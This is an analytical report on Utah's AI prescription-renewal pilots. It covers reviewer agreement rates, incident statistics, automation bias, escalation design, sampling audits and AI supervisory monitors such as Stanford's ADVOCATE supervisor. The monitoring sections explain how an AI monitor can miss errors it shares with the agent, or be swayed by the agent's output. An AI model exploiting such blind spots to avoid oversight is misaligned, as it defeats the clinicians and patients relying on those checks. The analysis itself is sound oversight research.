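|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agreed | 655 |
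| – first physician had doubts, second agreed with the agent | 43 |
| – neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Agent escalated the case | 280 |
| – physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| – physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% is generous because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first ones approved, and had questioned 9% of those, both physicians would have approved about 596 of the 720, or 83%. The 91% is a better summary because it reflects one physician's opinion of every recommended renewal.

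The results ease one concern raised earlier with the American College of Physicians' objection, that a program could score well on concordance by approving everything. Physicians would apparently have approved 742 of the 1,000 requests, made up of 655 of the agent's recommendations and 87 cases they thought it didn't need to escalate. A program that approved every request would therefore have matched them 74% of the time. The agent matched the first physician in 848 cases, or 85%, so it was distinguishing between cases to some extent.

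According to the slides for the licensing board, reviewers also agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. If that is right, the agent could hardly have scored higher, because no answer can match the judgment of two physicians who disagree. But their disagreement also makes the physicians a less reliable standard. In about two-thirds of the disputed renewals, the second physician disagreed with the first. An independent evaluator could have two physicians separately review the same random sample to find out how much of the 9% comes from the agent's mistakes rather than from differences between physicians.

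Those reviewers were physicians who worked for Doctronic, which needed good results to reach the second phase, though they also had the patients' interests and their professional reputations to consider. They judged each renewal on the information that the agent had gathered.

Neither news report says how many cases the percentages are based on, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Doctronic was still in its first phase about two months later, so the data probably cover fewer than 250 patients. The number of requests could be higher, since Pavelle says many patients return to renew a second or third drug. If there were 200 requests, the agent would have recommended renewal in 144, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 85% to 95%.

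### What the results imply for the later phases

If the same 1,000 requests arrived in the second phase, the agent would send all 720 recommended renewals to pharmacies, and a physician would read them only afterwards. A first physician would have questioned 65 of these renewals, and a second would also have questioned 22 of those. Most of the 65 would probably do no harm, since the usual complaint was missing information, such as a lab result that might well have been normal.

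In the third phase, physicians would check only 36 to 72 of the 720 cases the agent did not escalate. On average, these would include three to six of the 65 questionable renewals and one or two of the 22. Physicians would also handle the 280 escalated cases, so they would review 316 to 352 cases instead of 1,000. Cutting reviews by about two-thirds would be a substantial gain where doctors are scarce, but it would still leave them with a large share of the work.

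Doctronic could save more by escalating fewer requests. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing which escalations were overly cautious. This is safe only if the agent can reliably distinguish the 87 overly cautious escalations from the 193 that physicians wanted to see. Otherwise, it will also approve some requests that physicians would have wanted to see. The Office is in no hurry for the change, and described the overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

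Such a change also makes the earlier results less relevant. The 91% agreement was measured at the agent's cautious setting, when it passed more than a quarter of requests to a physician. The agent would now approve some cases it previously classed as doubtful, and agreement on those could be lower. Doctronic would need to measure agreement on those cases separately before relying on the old figure.

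### What "no serious incidents" can show

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious incidents in the first three months. This is good news, but a small pilot would probably have no serious incidents even if it were unacceptably dangerous.

The rule of three, the 3/*n* limit used earlier for MIRA's drug orders, gives a limit of 3/250, or 1.2%, for 250 patients. If each patient has a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance that all *n* patients avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 250 patients and a *p* of 1.2%, this is about 5%. At any higher rate, a group of 250 with no serious harm would be even less likely, so statisticians treat 1.2% as the highest rate reasonably compatible with the data.

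| Patients without a serious incident | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 250 (phase 1) | 1.2%, or about 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even if the first two phases recorded no serious harm, they would not rule out a rate of one patient in 1,000. At that rate, there would be a 29% chance of seeing no case among the first 1,250 patients. The true rate for common blood-pressure tablets is probably far lower than any of these limits, given how many people take them safely, but the pilot has so far added very little to what doctors already knew about the drugs.

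The calculation assumes the Office hears about every serious incident. Doctronic must report any complaint or adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but the agreement does not require it to follow up with every patient. A doctor treating an elderly man who fainted and broke his hip may not know that an agent renewed his pills. If the Office heard about only half of serious incidents, the limit for 250 patients would double to 2.4%. Doctronic could reduce this problem cheaply by calling each patient a month or two after the renewal.

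More importantly, a physician had approved every one of these renewals, so the clean record reflects the physicians' review as well as the agent's decisions. A better test of the agent alone is what would have happened if the renewals that physicians questioned had gone through. Doctronic gave the Office an analysis of the disagreements during the early months. It used a published scale to rate them as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk".

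This is better evidence than the incident count because it includes near misses, but the sample is also too small. Even if none of 144 recommended renewals was seriously dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be about 2%. Doctronic also made the ratings itself. The board slides list third-party validation of the reported data among the pilot's improvements, which should help if the evaluators can see whole cases as well as totals.

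The Office also had a third-party report from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The Office concluded that the vulnerabilities in the report were unlikely to harm typical users.

### Evidence of benefit

The Office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits. Users liked that they could make requests in several languages and at any hour, and some pharmacists found the service convenient when a patient's prescription had run out. Some feedback suggested that the agent took a more thorough history. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". People evidently find the service useful, but this is weak evidence that it keeps them on their medicine, because many of them might have got the renewal from their own doctor a few days later.

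Pavelle also said that friction in the system causes about 30% of the problem of people not taking their medicine. But Pavelle's examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug, which an AI renewal helps with only by saving the cost of a visit.

Most of the data for a better test already exist. Surescripts records when pharmacies dispense a drug, so Doctronic could count the days on which each patient had tablets available in the six months before and after joining. The test would need a comparison group, because people who have just run out of tablets are likely to improve even without the service. This group might be patients who tried to use the service but whose drug was not on the formulary, though they would have somewhat different diseases.

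### Conditions on records and riskier drugs

On 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's full health record before renewing a drug. It set out three options:

- Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the record from another provider or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
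- Option B would make Doctronic recommend one of these on the patient's first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

The Office chose Option B because it expected Option A to add only modestly to safety and to exclude people without a regular doctor. The second reason is less convincing, because someone with no regular doctor could still take the free appointment under Option A, and only people who refused both would lose access. Option B will at least show how many people refuse and why. If nearly everyone accepts, the state could later require it without excluding many people. If most decline, the agent will keep working from pharmacy data in cases where a full record would have helped.

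The memorandum also proposed conditions for several drugs that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had questioned:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for heart rhythm | Remove from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Ask about bleeding before every refill; start with a 30-day supply; physician visit at about day 90 with kidney tests, then review twice a year |
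| Prednisone and other steroids | No AI renewal of short courses with a falling dose; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone | Blood-chemistry panel within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

These conditions are sensible, but they leave the agent with less to do. A patient on long-term prednisone would see a physician every three months, and the agent can issue at most a three-month supply, so the physician could renew the prescription at the visit. The agent would be more useful for blood thinners, since it could cover the months between reviews.

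The table also has gaps, perhaps because the Office was responding to particular complaints. The formulary includes ticagrelor, a more potent drug of the same class as clopidogrel, but the memorandum does not name it. The memorandum also calls for blood tests with chlorthalidone but not with furosemide or spironolactone, two other diuretics on the formulary that can disturb the body's salt levels. A rule for each class of drug would make accidental omissions less likely.

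The state seems to have adopted much of this. According to the undated slides, it removed one drug (presumably flecainide), improved the requirements on health records, and clarified the process for certain drugs. The slides also mention changes to the terms of service to clarify liability.

### Where the pilot stood at the end of 2026

The original 12 months ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year at least 30 days before then, and the Office had to decide before the agreement expired. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. Utah does not appear to have announced an extension since then. If it granted one, the pilot can run until October 2027 at the latest. Otherwise, Doctronic's permission has lapsed, and the company owed the Office a final report in November on complaints,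 legal action and any harm to users.

The pilot has probably not progressed to unsupervised renewals either. The latest published account of its phase, from Fierce Healthcare about seven months after the January announcement, describes the pilot as still in phase one. The agent had therefore not renewed any prescription in Utah without a physician's approval by then, although Utah officials and many headlines had presented it as autonomous.

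The slow pace has two likely explanations. The Office may have held the pilot back until it was satisfied about safety, as it told the board it would. Or few people in Utah may have asked for renewals, even though Doctronic told the state that tens of thousands of people a day were using its general chatbot. Low demand would weaken the argument that many patients urgently need this service. The state could show which explanation is right by publishing the number of patients each month.

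The Office has started an independent review, but its findings do not appear to be public yet. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state also announced outside evaluators in October, along with its new pilots. Bruce reports that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, the state's best-known health systems, have signed on to the programme.

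### Legion Health and a stricter pass mark

In Utah's second prescribing pilot, Legion Health's agent renews maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions, such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by saying that as many as 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. The agent cannot start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must pass the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

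The phases resemble Doctronic's but count requests instead of patients, and they have pass marks:

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Physician approves first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physician checks every case afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
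| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |
| Agreement required | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | No figure announced |

To pass its first phase, Legion's agent can have at most four disagreements with physicians in 250 requests. Physicians agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommended renewals, a rate that would produce about 22 disagreements in 250. Even the more generous figure of 97% would produce seven or eight, so Doctronic would still fail Legion's test. The two programmes differ on this measure, although the state describes their safety standards as consistent.

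A fixed pass mark is an improvement because it lets the company and the public know in advance what would count as failure. The test is still fairly rough, since an agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one in eight chance of passing the first phase by luck. The much longer second phase should catch most such agents.

Legion could also reach the 98% mark without making its agent any safer. If the mark applies only to renewals that the agent recommends, Legion could have the agent escalate every slightly unusual request, leaving physicians to judge it on the easy ones. The reviewers could also become more lenient. Doctronic's physicians often disagreed with one another about whether a renewal needed more information. If Legion's disagree as often, even an excellent agent would struggle to reach 98%, and the company would have a reason to prefer reviewers who rarely object.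 The state could guard against both problems by publishing the escalation rate and choosing some of the reviewers.

Legion's narrow list of drugs should make the agent easier to test, but the main dangers depend on what patients disclose. Someone having suicidal thoughts may not tell a chatbot, or may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor. In its memorandum on Doctronic, the Office gives the example of a patient taking an SSRI who has been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since the last prescription. The diagnosis can make the drug risky, and pharmacy data would not necessarily show it. Doctronic's formulary also includes SSRIs, without the exclusions that Legion has to observe.

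Utah has not published results for Legion comparable to Doctronic's, as far as is known.

### First prescriptions and care plans

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots that could eventually provide drugs or care plans without human review. In one of them, Nolla Health's agent can issue a first prescription, which Doctronic's and Legion's agents cannot. When an agent renews a drug, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has usually taken the drug without serious trouble, but Nolla's agent has neither of these safeguards when it issues a first prescription.

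The state has limited the risk by choosing acne. Adults submit photographs of their face and answer set questions in the Nolla Derm app, which costs from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce. The agent can choose only from treatments that doctors have approved in advance, as ASCO AI in Oncology explains. These are all applied to the skin, and the app does not treat severe acne. The worst likely results are irritated skin or a few wasted months. However, doctors usually avoid some acne creams in pregnancy, and what looks like acne in a photograph may be a different skin disease.

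Physicians approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, review them daily for the next 500, and then check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Moving to retrospective review after only 100 patients seems reasonable for a cream, since a physician who reads the file the next day can tell the patient to stop using it before it does much harm.

Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. This is a limited test of an agent that also makes the diagnosis, because many kinds of mild acne respond to the same few creams. In a better test, dermatologists would examine a sample of patients in person, including some the agent turned away, and record how often it had mistaken another condition for acne.

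August AI's health app will authorise routine refills, much as Doctronic's does. Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for adult women who need pelvic-floor physical therapy. Neither pilot had begun by 8 October. Expect Fitness's agent will not prescribe drugs, but it will choose a course of treatment and adapt it to the patient, which Doctronic's and Legion's agents do not do. Pelvic-floor therapists often do a physical examination before planning treatment, whereas an online programme will have to rely on the symptoms women report.

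## Whether review by a clinician makes the care safer

Doctronic, Legion and Nolla begin with a physician approving each prescription, and critics of such pilots want that approval to continue. Both sides assume that the physician will stop the agent's mistakes, but a reviewer can also introduce mistakes by changing correct decisions.

Suppose an agent decides wrongly in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

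*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

so review reduces errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*s*. If the agent is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors, review helps as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than about 5.6% of the right decisions. If the agent is wrong in 1% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.5%. As agents improve, reviewers have to be more careful about overruling them.

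The formula counts all errors equally, so it undervalues cautious reviewers. Questioning a harmless renewal may delay it by a day or two, while stopping a dangerous one could save the patient's life. So a reviewer who spoils more decisions than they correct may still be worth having, but only if they catch the dangerous ones.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it conflicts with one's own judgment or the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main experiments. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from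 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

No patient depended on these readings, and few hospitals would use a system that was wrong so often. The weakness may also not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and did about equally badly with both. A senior doctor who signs off a junior colleague's work could probably make the same error.

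Doctors trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by more than 20 points. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

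Showing the evidence behind an answer can also mislead the doctor reviewing it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Each of 46 doctors answered a question, read CORA's answer and the cited passages, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When doctors who had been right at first saw a wrong answer from CORA, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, but they cast doubt on whether citations like AMIE's make an agent's plans easy to check.

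Automation bias causes little harm if the AI is rarely wrong. In a randomised trial of software for reading lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reported that the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings and that a pathologist adopted the error in only 12. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 tissue assessments, or about 7%. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

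A very reliable system may be harder to supervise. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely errs. A doctor who has approved 300 good prescription renewals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. An experiment in which a third of the AI's suggestions are wrong cannot measure this effect, because the frequent errors remind participants to be careful.

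### AI alone against doctors with AI

Several studies allow a comparison of doctors alone, doctors with AI and the AI alone. Each row below uses a different measure, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: complex diagnoses, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues: complex diagnoses, 70 doctors | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
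| Chanda and colleagues: dermatology questions, 46 doctors | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |
| Sivaraman and colleagues: complex sepsis treatment, 228 doctors | 47% | 56% | 32% |

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned doctors to use either ordinary reference tools or those tools plus GPT-4. GPT-4 alone did far better than the doctors who could consult it, possibly because they did not know how to question it well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that listed where its answer and the doctor's agreed and differed, with a critique of each. Doctors improved substantially with it, but still did no better than the AI alone. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's answer, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in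 52 cases and fell in 12.

Chanda and colleagues' counts let us treat the doctors as reviewers of CORA. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the doctors reached the right answer in 31 of these. But they gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right, so total errors rose from 92 to 128. The doctors caught about a third of CORA's errors and spoiled only about a tenth of its correct answers, but errors still rose because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

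Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave critical-care doctors up to six difficult cases in which they chose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Always following the AI's recommendation would have produced the best treatment in 32% of decisions. Doctors who saw the recommendation chose the best treatment in 56%, compared with 47% for unaided doctors, though this difference was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, doctors often chose a plan close to the recommended one, such as a slightly different dose. Some participants wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

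The table suggests that a doctor's review mainly helps when the doctor is better at the task than the AI. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made a similar argument in *JAMA* in August 2026. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which pairing people with a model improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. They think AI alone may soon outperform supervised AI at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease. Two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care, one as chief executive of an AI clinic company and the other as an investor in it.

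Emanuel and colleagues' conclusion is plausible for written cases, especially as current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but it is less certain for real care. A written case gives the doctor and the AI the same complete facts, so the doctor loses a main advantage, being able to find out something the AI does not know. A physician reviewing a renewal, for example, could phone the hospital that discharged the patient. The scores are also averages, so they do not show whether the doctors caught the errors that would have done the most harm.

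Doctors may also give too little weight to an AI's advice. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, AI assistance did not improve their performance on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, attributed this to "automation neglect", according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. Reviewers need to know which of the AI's decisions to doubt, because telling them to be more sceptical in general would make this problem worse.

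### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A reviewer who rarely does the work may gradually get worse at judging it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. The study compared the three months before the centres introduced AI software with the three months after. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall remained after adjustment for other differences. But the study was not randomised, and the mix of patients or the season could explain some of the change.

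In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, though the rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

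The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish one. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish estimate. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller adenomas. Its experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better examinations, but the study followed only six doctors.

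Clinical agents could affect doctors' skills more than colonoscopy software does. A doctor using that software still performs the whole examination, while an agent that takes histories and adjusts doses leaves the doctor only its notes to read. Future reviewers may never have done much of this work themselves. A health system could guard against this by having reviewers regularly see patients without the agent, but that would use some of the time the agent was meant to save.

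### Google's guardrailed AMIE

The experiments above mostly gave doctors advice about their own cases. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to real supervision, in which an agent interviews the patient and a doctor decides later. The agent was a version of Google's AMIE called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE.

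The patient chats with g-AMIE by text. A second program checks each of g-AMIE's messages before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a personal treatment recommendation. When g-AMIE has enough information, it drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary-care doctor opens both beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This is still prior review, but the doctor does not have to be present during the interview.

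Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. A group of 20 early-career primary-care doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions as g-AMIE. The supervising doctors did not know who had taken each history. The leading diagnosis was right in 82% of cases for g-AMIE, 53% for the early-career doctors, and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues warn that the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working and would probably do better in ordinary practice.

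The supervising doctors approved g-AMIE's message, often after editing it, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left it equally good in 43. The edits brought no significant improvement across the quality measures.

The supervisors made some useful changes. They consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and they often added tests or advised more urgent care. These additions could matter more to safety than a small change in the list of diagnoses. Some edits may have scored badly because the supervisor wanted a shorter note than the evaluators did.

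Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a case than they had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study, so a doctor could handle about two-thirds more patients. That gain is worthwhile, but far below the thousands more patients that Doctronic's co-founder hopes doctors will manage. A firm could save more time by having doctors skim the notes, but they would probably catch fewer errors. Even at the pace recorded, supervisors found the work tiring, and some wanted to contact the patient directly, which the system did not allow.

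### Handing a case to a clinician

When clinicians do not read every case in advance, patients depend on the agent to refer the difficult ones to them. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare a clinician in this position to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. They argue that AI is much worse at recognising its limits than at passing medical exams. In the Boston clinic, AMIE's confidence did not predict its accuracy.

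An agent therefore needs other reasons to escalate, including:

- warning signs such as chest pain, even when the patient came about something else
- missing or contradictory information, such as a dose that differs between the bottle and the pharmacy record
- a condition, drug or kind of patient outside its approved tasks
- a patient who asks for a person, or who does not seem to understand the questions

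The clinician who takes over needs to know why the agent stopped, how urgent the case is, what it could not check and what it has told the patient. If the woman renewing lisinopril mentions a recent hospital stay, the agent could tell the clinician that she was in hospital for a kidney problem three weeks ago, that it could not obtain the discharge notes, that she has four tablets left and that she expects a call today. This would help more than a note that reads only "needs review".

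Goodman and Morgan note that too little information can leave a patient without proper care, while too much can obscure the important detail or lead to unnecessary tests. Mistakes may also be hard to notice in a fluent summary. In one note, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would probably have agreed, so the transcript has to be easy to search.

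Clinicians do not necessarily copy what an AI gives them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a chatbot took histories and prepared specialists for the visit. The researchers found no systematic differences between the notes of specialists who had its help and the notes of those who did not. This suggests the specialists still made their own decisions, but it does not show whether they would have noticed an error in the history.

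Escalating too often wastes clinicians' time and makes alarms less credible. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 cases are dangerous, and an agent escalates 9 of those along with 10% of the safe ones. Clinicians would receive 108 cases, only one in 12 of them dangerous, and after a few weeks they might start to skim. In an independent test that Sánchez describes, about 88% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system in hundreds of US hospitals, were false, and the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

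Escalating too few cases is harder to notice than escalating too many, because the missed cases aren't sent to a clinician. To measure how often this happens, staff have to review some of the cases the agent didn't escalate.

### What a sample of decisions can find

Utah's pilots eventually rely on physicians reviewing a sample of the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a month and 1% are wrong. If physicians read a random 5%, they see 50 decisions. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the chance that the sample contains an error is about 39%. With a 10% sample, that chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

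Of ten errors in a month, a 5% sample contains 0.5 on average and a 10% sample contains one. The physicians must also recognise the errors in the sample. If they catch only half, the chance of finding at least one in a month falls to about 22% with the 5% sample and 39% with the 10% sample.

Sampling works better over longer periods. In six months, a 5% sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error. But a firm also needs to know whether the agent is getting worse. Suppose a new model doubles the error rate to 2%. A six-month sample would then contain about six errors instead of three. If the firm investigated only when it found seven or more, it would have few false alarms, but it would miss the change about 60% of the time. Over those six months, the new model would have made about 120 wrong decisions.

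Serious errors are even harder to find. If one decision in 1,000 is dangerous, a monthly 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including one. Physicians can find more errors in the same number of files by reviewing the riskiest decisions, such as those involving blood thinners or recent hospital stays. If half of the agent's ten errors are among the riskiest 100 decisions, reading all 100 would turn up five errors on average instead of one. Physicians should still read a few random files, because the agent may make mistakes in cases that nobody thought were risky.

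### ADVOCATE's heart-failure agent and AI supervisor

An AI monitor could read every file. The US government is funding one through its heart-care programme, ADVOCATE. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page, the programme's patient-facing agent is meant to adjust appointments, medicines, diet and exercise on its own, while a separate AI monitors it in use. The programme aims to bring heart care to more of the country, including the nearly half of US counties without a cardiologist.

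ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. It has selected these teams:

| Role | Teams |
|---|---|
| Patient-facing agent | Atman Health, Tempus AI, UpDoc |
| Supervisory AI | Stanford University |
| Deployment in health systems | Duke University, Kaiser Permanente |
| Independent evaluation | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

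The patient-facing teams must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that ARPA-H planned to drop some groups after a year, and that the programme's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, thought the supervisor was harder to build than the agent. Warraich said the programme focuses on heart failure because a technology needs a specific intended use, and the FDA cannot authorise a general AI doctor. John Whyte of the AMA objected that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raised serious safety concerns.

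UpDoc checks every action its language model proposes against rules written by clinicians before carrying it out. Stanford's supervisor will work in three stages, each needing more resources than the last. It will pick out unusual cases, screen them against rules, and then have a slower agent investigate and explain each suspicious claim. It is meant to work for any disease, so that other agents could use it later.

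There are no results yet, but other trials suggest that such a monitor could be useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in half of them. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. The ratings helped these doctors decide which recommendations to doubt, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

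A monitor could also make much better use of reviewers' time than random sampling. If it flagged nine of the ten wrong decisions in the earlier example and 5% of the sound ones, physicians would have about 59 files to read each month, nine of them containing errors. A random 5% sample would take almost as long to read but would contain only half an error on average.

An AI monitor is less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose an agent makes ten errors, and five of them come from something both systems misunderstand or from facts that neither has. If the monitor catches 90% of the others, more than half of the errors remain. Using models from different companies should help with shared misunderstandings, but no monitor can find a discharge note that is missing from the record. A monitor may also be influenced by the work it is checking. Everett and colleagues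 told their AI to analyse each case independently, but its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it could see the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it could not. A monitor should therefore make its own assessment before it sees the agent's decision.

A good automated monitor could take over much of the routine reading, along with checks for known drug interactions and sudden changes in the agent's behaviour. It could also stop an action within seconds, which a physician reading files the next morning cannot do. It cannot examine a swollen leg, though it could prompt a nurse to do so. Its alerts cannot show what it misses, so clinicians would still have to review a random sample of the cases it passed and follow patients to find harm that both the agent and the monitor had missed.

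### When approval adds safety

The evidence partly supports having clinicians approve each decision. Review can make care safer when the clinician knows, or can find out, something that the agent does not. A cardiologist who has the discharge notes and can call the patient is a real safeguard. A physician who sees only the agent's summaries of routine renewals and agrees with almost all of them probably adds little. Doctronic's reviewers were in between, since they questioned 9% of renewals, usually because information was missing. Those questions improve safety only if somebody then obtains the information.

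The clinician also needs enough time and skill to reach an independent judgment. The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should decide before they see the agent's answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's view first did better on the diagnosis and next steps, probably because the AI was usually right. If an agent is rarely wrong, it may be better for clinicians to concentrate on the few cases where the patient's history, a fixed rule or a separate monitor gives a reason for doubt.

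Firms could measure how well their reviewers work by adding invented cases with known errors to the queue and recording how many the reviewers catch. Airports test luggage screeners in the same way, using images of weapons. Firms should also include difficult cases that the agent handled correctly, to see how often reviewers introduce errors. If reviewers approve most of the dangerous cases, their approval may determine who is blamed for harm, but it does not make patients safer.

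## Who may permit an agent to practise, and on what evidence

Even if an agent did better without a clinician approving its decisions, its maker would need legal permission to run it without that approval. In the United States, states license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, which include much of the software that diagnoses or treats disease. An agent that prescribes may need both a state licence and FDA authorisation, since it does a doctor's work and is also a company's product.

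### State licences and sandboxes

The Utah Medical Licensing Board regards overseeing refills as "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce the rules against Doctronic's agent, but the state did not give the agent a licence. According to National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026), the state had already made similar agreements with ElizaChat, which has a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps to diagnose dental conditions.

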